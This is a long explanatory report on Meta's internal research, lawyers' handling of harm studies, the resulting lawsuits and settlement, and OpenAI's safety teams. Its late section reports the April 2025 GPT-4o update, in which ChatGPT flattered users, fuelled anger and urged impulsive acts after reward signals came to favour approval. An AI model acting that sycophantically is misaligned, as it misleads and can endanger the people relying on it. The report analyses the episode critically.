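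The task force also found that nearly 43% of "Stop the Steal" groups contained at least five items that incited violence, compared with 0.89% of all civic groups. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a group with 50,000 members will reach five such items much sooner than one with 50. But a nearly 50-fold gap is too large to attribute to group size without checking, and the task force found militia members in the groups too.

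### Whether the break-up contributed to 6 January

The review became well known for the phrase "helped incite". In the fuller sentence quoted by BuzzFeed News, it said that "election delegitimizing movements" grew, spread conspiracy theories and helped incite the insurrection. Michigan Public, however, reported the phrase as an admission by Facebook about itself. The task force did criticize Facebook's enforcement. It wrote that staff had looked at groups one by one and removed each only when it broke enough rules, so they missed the movement that connected them. Facebook had rules against fake accounts but little policy for what the task force called "coordinated authentic harm", by real people using their real names.

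All of that was true in November, when Civic Integrity still existed. The team could not stop the groups when they were growing fastest, so its later break-up can't explain that growth. It also could not make policy alone. Before the break-up, leaders had rejected a proposal from integrity staff to limit false election claims by prominent accounts such as Trump's.

*Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a 122-page draft by investigators for the House January 6th Committee, states that 6 January was not a major target until Trump promised a "wild" protest in a tweet on 19 December. Chakrabarti's team had been broken up on 2 December, more than two weeks earlier. The committee did not publish the draft with its final report, as Hendrix (2023) explains in *Read the January 6 Committee Social Media Report*.

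Haugen told investigators she was not sure who should have moved staff onto the coming protest, but supposed it would have been Rosen. The company had also scheduled performance reviews for the week of 4 January, and these took so much time that people often set aside other work to finish them. A team responsible for elections would have been more likely to ask the company to postpone the reviews.

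Facebook was still monitoring events, however. Fortune (2021) reported that the election war room stayed open until after the inauguration, and Haugen's own documents suggest that staff were on duty from 4 January for the Senate runoffs in Georgia. The committee's investigators found little sign that law enforcement had warned the platforms about 6 January.

The break-up therefore probably made a bad response somewhat worse, but decisions by senior leaders mattered more. According to the committee's draft, senior staff advised these leaders to study false claims of election theft, but they declined on the grounds that a study would "only create momentum and expectation for action". Brian Fishman, who led the policy team for dangerous organisations, told the committee that Facebook should have acted more forcefully and could have used an existing policy on coordinated social harm. He did not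 favour a general ban on denying the election result, because he thought Facebook could not have defended one when so much of the right-wing media was denying the result.

The investigators expected to find that platforms held back to protect their profits, but found little direct evidence of this here. More often, platforms held back for fear of angering the right. Haugen remembered at least one exception, from 2020, when staff warned that a group Facebook had closed for violence could return with the same name and administrators and a clean record. She was in the review meeting where Facebook decided against aggressive action because it would have slightly slowed the growth of new groups. She had heard that Facebook did something about the problem later, but did not know what.

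Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the riot on Facebook's handling of one set of measures. He pointed out that the company had also banned more than 890 militarised movements, labelled false claims and paused political advertising, and that the people who broke the law were responsible for doing so. He was right about the riot as a whole, because Trump and his allies had many ways to reach people besides Facebook, and some of the most specific planning took place on sites such as TheDonald.win, where users discussed building a gallows and shared maps of the tunnels under the Capitol.

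But most of Rosen's critics inside the company claimed only that Facebook had warnings and did less than it could have, and his reply is weaker against that claim. He wrote that Facebook had expected a contested result and planned "specifically for that scenario". The task force, however, described attacks on the legitimacy of the result as "new territory" for which few policies existed on election night. On 8 January, two days after the riot, BuzzFeed News still found 66 active "Stop the Steal" groups.

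### The experiments with outside academics

During the same election, Facebook took part in some of the largest experiments ever run on how a social network affects political opinions. It gave 17 outside academics access to data and let them change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. Facebook told senators that it had not chosen or paid these researchers and could not restrict their conclusions. The researchers also registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project, discloses that Meta did pay to recruit participants and collect data.

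The first four papers, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, appeared in July 2023. Three reported experiments. One replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, and the others tested the effects of reshares and of posts from like-minded sources. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the changes greatly affected what people saw and how much they used the platforms, but did not notably alter political attitudes over three months.

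This is good evidence that a quick fix to the feed would not make Americans less polarised. It also counts against one of Haugen's proposals, a return to chronological feeds. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* notes that the leaked documents never treated such a feed as a reasonable alternative.

Critics later objected that Facebook's emergency measures were active during the experiments. Each experiment compared a changed feed with the normal one, but the measures had altered the normal feed in those weeks. Demotions, for example, affect a ranked feed but not one sorted by time. Suppose that 10 in every 100 posts in the ordinary ranked feed came from unreliable publishers, that the emergency measures cut this to 7, and that a feed sorted by time contained 8 (all invented numbers). The ranked feed would look slightly better in the experiment, although it would have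 been worse for most of the year. The test of reshares had a similar problem if Facebook was already slowing the spread of political reshares for everyone.

The emergency measures probably don't explain the whole result. The largest change to news ranking came only after the election, and long-held opinions may not change in three months, whatever people see in their feeds. In a trial cited by one of the data scientists who resigned in December, leaving Facebook for a month reduced hostility to the other party by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Rearranging the feed would presumably have a smaller effect, which could be hard to detect.

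The experiments also measured average changes among volunteers. Most of the people "Stop the Steal" recruited already believed the election had been stolen, so the movement did not need to change the average user's opinions. Facebook gave 137 people a way to gather those who already believed it.

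## What happened to the research, and to Meta, after the leak

Meta kept studying harm after the Facebook Files, but its executives and lawyers controlled the work more closely. On 15 September 2021, the day after the Wall Street Journal's article on Instagram and teenage girls, Zuckerberg emailed senior colleagues to say that recent events had made him consider whether to "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". The email's subject line included the words "privileged and confidential", according to The Verge's report as republished by Digitpatrox.

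Zuckerberg complained that Meta's research brought it criticism that other companies avoided by doing less. According to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*, he gave the example of Apple, which did not seem to study these problems. He had a point. The Journal could report how girls with body-image problems felt about Instagram because Instagram had asked them. A reporter could not write the same article about a company that had not done this research, even if its app did more harm.

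Several executives defended the research. David Ginsberg, a vice president of product, argued that Meta should do it to build good products and keep it separate from concerns about public image. According to Infobae's *Zuckerberg (Meta) sopesó dejar de investigar daños sociales en sus plataformas* (2026), the leadership decided to continue the work but centralised it and supervised it more closely. Less than six weeks after asking in his email whether the research should continue, Zuckerberg told financial analysts that the company had "an open culture, where we encourage discussion and research on our work" (Fortune, 2021).

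The company's reluctance predated the leak. In autumn 2018, Facebook researchers proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endlessly scrolling feeds. They considered inviting Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist and critic of the industry. Duffy (2026) reports in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* that staff worried he might suggest changes the product teams would refuse. The company never carried out the audit. A Meta spokesperson told Duffy that other research on the subject had informed parental controls and default settings for teenagers, including one that mutes notifications overnight.

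In 2022 Meta also closed its Responsible Innovation team, whose more than 20 members, including ethicists, looked for ethical problems in its products. The team had advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter potential partners by race. PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'* reports that Meta said most members would do similar work in other departments and that future work would be more "issue-specific". Facebook had given a similar reason for dispersing Civic Integrity. Specialists who work in a product team can influence it earlier, but they are less likely to notice a problem that nobody has assigned to them.

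### What the lawyers told researchers

Two former researchers on Meta's virtual-reality products told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that company lawyers had interfered with their work. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, had spent six years at Meta. The company had resumed selling headsets in Germany in 2022 after a two-year ban over user data, and Sattizahn understood that his research there was meant to show the headsets were safe. His team found that underage children using them faced demands for sex acts and nude photos. He testified that Meta "demanded that we erase any evidence of such dangers that we saw", and that lawyers had threatened his job and his colleague Cayce Savage's (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*). He said Meta had told the Washington Post that the lawyers were giving research guidance.

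Savage estimated, from experience rather than measurement, that any child in a social space in virtual reality would encounter something very inappropriate. If lawyers did prevent researchers from collecting the data, as the two alleged, the company has little basis for criticizing the estimate as rough.

The next month a judge ruled on documents that recorded advice of this kind. The District of Columbia was suing Meta over its effects on young users, and Meta wanted to take back four documents it had handed over. It claimed attorney-client privilege, which lets clients keep confidential conversations with their lawyers out of court. The privilege has an exception for clients who use a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud, and some courts extend that exception to other serious misconduct.

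Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents, which dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, she described their contents:

- In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them.
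- Another concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health.
- The last was about a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability, and ordered the company to produce the documents. She added that whether Meta had in fact acted on the advice "is not a question before the Court".

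Meta called these "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said no findings had been deleted or destroyed, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Even if no findings were deleted, that doesn't answer the whole complaint, because a study that lawyers block produces no findings to delete.

Lawyers can have good reasons to review research. For example, a lawyer who corrected the misleading headline on Instagram's "one in three teen girls" slide would have made the slide more accurate. Advice to remove a passage because an investigator might use it serves a different purpose, though an email asking someone to "update" a document could mean either.

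Other courts were more willing to protect the lawyers' advice. The plaintiffs in the federal litigation in California relied on Williams's decision about the same four documents to argue that the lawyers had encouraged employees to alter evidence (EDRM, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, 2026). But in January 2026 a federal judge decided that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain documents about Meta's youth research (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang again rejected the exception, for messages in which lawyers urged changes to a slide deck, but ordered Meta to hand over the original deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026).

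Meta meanwhile asked the District's highest court to overturn Williams's ruling. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported Meta, objecting that Williams had expanded the exception. According to *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* (Varona, 2026), the court refused on 16 July because Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to that relief. That standard is demanding, so the refusal does not mean the court would have decided as Williams did.

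Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the states' trial in Oakland, took another approach that August. She said a lawyer's comments on ongoing research were usually business advice, which the privilege does not cover. She explained that if a lawyer told a researcher to turn report "A" into report "A1", the instruction might stay secret, but the researcher could describe what was in A. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she protected one lawyer's opinion in full. She also doubted whether Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a trial about Instagram and Facebook.

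Her approach lets a court learn what the research found without deciding whether the lawyers did anything wrong. It works only if the first version still exists or someone remembers what it contained.

### The presentation for Mosseri

On 25 August 2026, jurors in Oakland heard about a presentation on teenagers' safety that Instagram employees had prepared in July 2023 for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. The employees had found that the audience for content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders was 2.5 times bigger among teenagers than among adults. Teenagers also viewed content that Instagram was not supposed to recommend to them, at 1.5 times the adult rate.

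A company lawyer told the employees to remove these statistics to "limit" Mosseri's "exposure to this information", according to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. Atkins (2026) reported that the aim was to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". Francesco Fogu, a director of product design, testified that the request surprised him because nobody had told him to hide data from leadership before. The presentation is probably the one in the last of the four documents that Williams had read.

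Mosseri said he had not known about it and wasn't encouraging his team to hide anything. He understood the lawyers' job as making sure documents were accurate and made sense. But the messages shown in court contained a different reason for removing these figures.

Some of the testimony helped Meta. Fogu said he was eventually allowed to give the leaders the figures orally, and that the presentation linked to reports containing them. He also called the presentation the "catalyst" for Instagram's teen accounts, which have tighter default settings. So the lawyer's advice probably did not keep the finding from Instagram's leaders or stop them from acting on it, but it did make it harder to prove later that Mosseri had seen the figures.

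Mosseri had also given the public an incomplete picture of one safety feature. In 2021 Instagram launched Take a Break, which prompts users to pause after a set time. Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of the people who used it kept it on, but an internal document showed that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used it. At those rates, about 16 of every 1,000 teenagers would have kept it on. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed the lower figure, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). He pointed out that Meta made the feature a default for teenagers in late 2024, but that was after the states had sued.

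### The documents of October 2026

More internal documents became public that October, after Gonzalez Rogers criticised Meta's privilege claims. *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the company had rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's impact on teenagers' health and had set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist who links social media to declining mental health.

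The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor, who has compared technology companies' treatment of research with the tobacco industry's, summarised the files in *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026). In her account, frustrated researchers ask whether "legal" would approve a study that covered only social support and positive outcomes. She also describes plans to have the National Academies of Sciences assess social media and young people's mental health. Meta hoped to "greatly shape" the questions. If it could not, it planned to work with another group and make sure the assessment left out product features.

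The researchers' question is the most worrying part because it suggests they had started to design studies around what lawyers would allow. Suppose a study finds that Instagram helps 60% of teenagers with loneliness and harms the sleep of 20%. A version limited to positive outcomes would report the first number accurately and give readers no reason to suspect the second. O'Connor, a critic of the industry, gives no dates for the messages, so they can't show when this began or how common it was.

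The plan against Haidt doesn't prove that academics who disagree with him were working for Meta. *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) quotes denials from Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has criticised Haidt's book, and Andrew Gelman, a statistician who an executive apparently hoped would attack the book. Heer adds that Haidt's evidence may be weaker than he believes. Meta's plan has made that harder to discuss, because readers may now suspect any scientist who says so of working for Meta.

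Many more files may follow. In September the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged a "culture of privilege abuse", citing hats made for Instagram staff and embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judge ordered Meta to review 300 documents again. By 20 October the dispute covered 170,000 documents. *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers refused to let Meta check them with an AI tool, and that Meta agreed to a review under an independent special master.

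On 13 November, the plaintiffs asked the judge to punish Meta. They said Meta itself had found about 93% of the documents reviewed so far to be wrongly withheld or redacted. Infobae's *Demandantes piden sancionar a Meta por usar el secreto legal* (2026) reports that Meta called the motion a litigation tactic and said its lawyers had acted in good faith. In March, Meta had described the files released by an earlier review as a small fraction of the more than 2.4 million it had produced. Both sides' numbers may be accurate, since 170,000 is about 7% of 2.4 million. But documents that a company withholds are more likely than the rest to contain something damaging, so their share of the total is a poor measure of their importance.

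### The verdicts and the settlement

The research also became evidence in expensive trials. In New Mexico, a jury found against Meta in March 2026 in a case about the safety of minors, and the judge made a further order after a second phase of the trial. CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case* reports that the judgments from the two phases total $942 million. The court also ordered Meta to introduce age verification and time limits.

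The first of more than 1,500 lawsuits by individuals went to trial in Los Angeles early that year. Duffy reported that Meta's executives told jurors that use of its apps could become problematic but was not an addiction. The company's own researchers, however, had once proposed to study "addictive"-like behaviour.

The states' case ended much sooner than expected. Meta settled with 47 states and several other jurisdictions on 26 August, the day after Mosseri began testifying, and Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement within hours. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

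News reports gave different totals for the settlement because they counted different things. Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) gives a guaranteed amount of $12 billion and a maximum of $17.1 billion, which many reports rounded to $17 billion. According to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial*, Meta's own figure was $18 billion, which apparently included Texas. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) confirms that Texas had a separate agreement and that the two agreements together could cost about $18 billion.

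| Part | Approximate amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed payments to the states | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Payments that depend on rivals | $5.1 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Texas (by subtraction) | $0.9 billion | $18 billion |

Meta put the part that depends on rivals slightly higher, at $5.3 billion. It said it would pay this only if YouTube and TikTok together paid the same amount and adopted similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit and a block on night-time use. Bansal and Hendrix also list Snap among the companies that would have to accept equivalent duties. The condition addresses Meta's reasonable concern about losing teenagers to apps with looser limits. It also gives the states a reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

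Meta will spread its payments over ten years. If it pays the full $17.1 billion, that comes to $1.7 billion a year, or about three days of its 2025 revenue. In NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom called the sum "not exactly pocket change" but "hardly a body blow". The agreement also released Meta from future liability over Cambridge Analytica.

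The product changes may matter more than the money. Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. It must also hide like counts on minors' posts, which it had tested years earlier in Project Daisy, and bar cosmetic-surgery filters for minors. Zuckerberg had rejected a ban on such filters in 2020.

Arturo Béjar, who had testified at the trial, said the settlement "addresses but does not solve very significant problems which remain". He wanted Meta to be required to survey teenagers about experiences such as unwanted sexual advances and publish the answers. The main reported terms include controls on bullying but no such requirement. Jennifer King, a researcher at Stanford, noted that the agreement also does not address infinite scroll. Florida refused to sign because it considered the terms too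 weak.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, replied to such doubts in general terms, saying the settlement "addresses the concerns at the core of our lawsuit" and would bring changes within months rather than after years of litigation. This is a fair defence of settling, since a verdict might have brought more money but appeals could have delayed any change to the apps. It is less convincing for the experiences in Béjar's survey, because a two-hour limit does not prevent a girl from receiving a sexual message while she is using the app.

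An independent auditor will check whether Meta carries out the terms and how well they work. The auditor may interview staff and examine systems, raw data, internal documents and communications needed for that purpose. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The auditor can report directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. Jeff Allen, of the non-profit Integrity Institute, welcomed this but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Parents would therefore have to rely on the states' judgement that the features work. The states could also compare the auditor's data with what Meta tells the public, to help enforce a court order against misleading statements about safety features.

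### The incentive not to know

The plaintiffs used Meta's research to argue that the company had known about harms and concealed them. Courts have good reason to punish concealment, but a company that expects such punishment may decide not to study whether its products cause harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sees a 40% chance that a new feature harms teenagers. A $2 million study would settle the question. If the study finds harm, removing the feature would cost $100 million in revenue. If the company keeps the feature anyway, a court will order it to pay $500 million. If it keeps a harmful feature without running the study, it will pay only $20 million, because nobody can prove that it knew.

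| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Study the feature and remove it if harmful | 2 + 0.4 × 100 = $42 million |
| Study the feature and keep it regardless | 2 + 0.4 × 500 = $202 million |
| Don't study the feature | 0.4 × 20 = $8 million |

A company that cares only about money will not run the study. Raising the $500 million penalty to $5 billion would not change that, because the company can already avoid this penalty by not running the study. But there is also a $20 million penalty for harm that the company could have discovered but didn't look for. If that penalty rose above $105 million, running the study would be cheaper than skipping it.

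Real companies have other reasons to do research. Ginsberg thought it led to better products, and a study that finds no harm is useful in court. Under negligence law, a company can also be liable for harms it should have known about, so avoiding research usually carries legal risk too. But Zuckerberg's comparison with Apple shows that the problem does occur in practice. The tobacco industry faced a harsher version of it. After Babel's *Meta's Legal Team Abandoned Its Ethical Duties* recounts how an industry lawyer, Ernest Pepples, described an "honesty option" of admitting that smoking killed people. He conceded that this would expose the companies to catastrophic liability, and they rejected it.

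The incentive affects what people write down as well as what they study. When Instagram's staff had to take numbers off Mosseri's slides but could still say them aloud, the company kept the benefit of the research and reduced the evidence that he had seen it. Stronger privilege would protect such arrangements, but staff might stop asking lawyers for advice they need if privilege were weakened. Williams acknowledged this risk in her ruling, quoting the old remark that half of a decent lawyer's work is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop".

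Not studying a harm protects a company unless someone outside looks for the harm or a rule requires the company to look. Under the settlement, the auditor can learn that a time limit fails even if Meta declines to study it, but this applies only to the features the settlement covers. A company that launches a product for teenagers outside those terms, and never studies how it affects them, still has much less to fear from its own files than Meta did.

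## OpenAI's flattering model update and the closure of its safety teams

Companies sometimes miss a harm because they have no test for it. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter people and agree with them whether or not they were right. AI researchers call this sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but some of its staff had noticed before the release that something was wrong.

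### What changed in training

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default language model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains such models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them on several reward signals (such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users), and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weight given to each signal influences how the chatbot behaves, much as the points for comments and shares in MSI influenced Facebook's News Feed.

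The April update combined several changes, including one to the chatbot's memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A man asks ChatGPT about his weak business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the feedback signal scores the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

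| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If two changes each add 20 percentage points to the weight on feedback, the honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, training starts to favour flattery. Engineers who tested the changes separately would have seen no problem.

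### The testers' warning

OpenAI checks a new model with automated evaluations and safety tests. Experienced staff also talk to it, in what they call "vibe checks", and a small group of users tries it in an A/B test. The evaluations of this update generally looked good, and the users seemed to like it. Four people at the company told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that users of this version, which staff called HH, were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

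The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and others worried about its tone. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team raised the subject on Slack but not in its formal test results. Even so, someone who read only OpenAI's account would not learn that staff had identified the problem by name.

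OpenAI decided that the testers' impressions did not outweigh the good results, and later called its decision to release the update "the wrong call". A feeling that a chatbot is slightly off is only weak evidence of harm, but OpenAI could have had better evidence. Its published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. With such a test, the Model Behavior team could have measured sycophancy and reported the result alongside the A/B results. Facebook's Common Ground team similarly had no way to measure hostility when it tried to defend its proposals.

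The A/B test was also a poor way to detect this fault. People enjoy flattery, so a test of which answers they prefer may favour a sycophantic model. Counting return visits has a similar weakness, because someone might come back every day for praise that does them no good.

### The withdrawal, and the version that replaced it

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

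OpenAI published a short explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a detailed one on 2 May. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called the first "paper thin". The second was unusually frank for a company because it described the testers' doubts and the decision to overrule them.

OpenAI was much faster than Facebook, which took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions. The fault in ChatGPT was also easier to spot, because users could read the flattery for themselves. A Facebook user couldn't see why an angry post was at the top of the feed.

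The replacement was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that staff called GG, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose GG because an older version would have lost recent improvements in maths, science and coding. This choice is closer to Facebook's decisions about ranking than the original mistake was, because by then OpenAI knew about the problem and accepted some of it to keep those improvements.

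The same reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. For example, a California teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. The cases also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

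OpenAI had earlier reasons to look for such harm. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher there, tested how its technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance. She told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In autumn 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may use chatbots more. But it was a good reason not to treat more frequent use as a sign that a new version was better for people.

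In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

### What OpenAI changed in its release process

In May 2025, OpenAI promised that problems such as deception, invented facts or a flawed personality could block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. Previously, the safety tests that could stop a release had mostly dealt with malicious users, while tests for deception and invented facts had mainly tracked progress. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests, planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch, and said it would explain the known limitations of even small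 updates.

These changes, especially the commitment to let a tester's judgement block a launch, address what went wrong with HH. But OpenAI didn't say who would decide when testers and metrics disagreed, and the pressure to favour the metrics continued. According to four employees, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen". He said the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

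### Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Between 2024 and 2026 OpenAI also closed three teams that worked on its longer-term aims. The company's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at intellectual tasks, benefits all of humanity.

| Team | Closed | Remit | Where its staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people | Other research teams |
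| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Economists to the chief economist's group, others to several teams |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Promoting the company's mission to staff and the public | Seven people to other teams |

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. People often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, a much larger promise. If the company had a hypothetical 1,000 chips in July 2023 and 10,000 two years later, the team's 200 chips would fall from 20% of the total to 2%. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never fulfilled even the actual promise and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

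Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. Sutskever left without criticising the company and said he was confident it would build AGI safely. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply across its research, much as Facebook had said about Civic Integrity. Leike had an interest in defending his team's share of resources, but his complaint about computing power is unusually easy to check, because OpenAI could publish how much the team requested and how much it received.

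Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left that October, and the company dispersed the team. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready for AGI, and he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He accepted that a company could reasonably limit what its staff published, but the limits had become too much for him. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

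Mission Alignment took over some of Brundage's projects and lasted another 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed the closure in February 2026. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, OpenAI described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand its mission, and called the change a routine reorganisation. OpenAI said the staff would do similar work elsewhere.

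On that description, closing Mission Alignment is weak evidence that OpenAI cared less about safety, because the team had seven people and mainly worked on communication. Superalignment's closure is stronger evidence, since that team did technical research and both its leaders left in the same week. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, became chief futurist. He left OpenAI in July 2026 and planned to keep working on safe AI outside a major developer. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) reports that he told staff no specific incident had prompted his decision.

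### Who does the safety work now

Since July 2026, OpenAI's safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who was already head of alignment. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after this reorganisation, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff to influence models and launches earlier.

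That is a sensible reason for a merger, because a safety team that first sees a model a week before launch can do little except object. The risk is that Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and safety, and has to choose between them when they conflict. Facebook's policy organisation faced a similar problem because it had to apply the content rules and also keep governments happy. OpenAI paused some training over safety concerns that summer, so such concerns could still stop work after the merger.

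In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) first wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that no single team still had a complete view of the risks, then added the company's reply that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff inside existing teams are responsible for these subjects, but they disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team.

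Preparedness is the most like Civic Integrity of these cases, because its staff judged specific dangers in products the company was about to release. If Jain can compare the three areas and delay a launch, OpenAI may have lost little by organising the work this way. But if the specialists answer mainly to the teams building the models, executives could overrule them one at a time, a risk Facebook also took when it spread its integrity staff across the company.

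Several experienced people have left as well, including Heidecke and Achiam. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also names Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios gives no reason for their departures, so they show that OpenAI lost experience but not that it overruled any of these people.

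### Hitzig's warning about advertising

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026, the same week the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay republished by DT Next, she accepted that ads could pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription. She wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and she objected to building an advertising business on what they had said.

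Hitzig compared OpenAI with Facebook, which once promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes. She wrote that these promises eroded gradually under pressure from advertising. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its rules but feared that later ones would not, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

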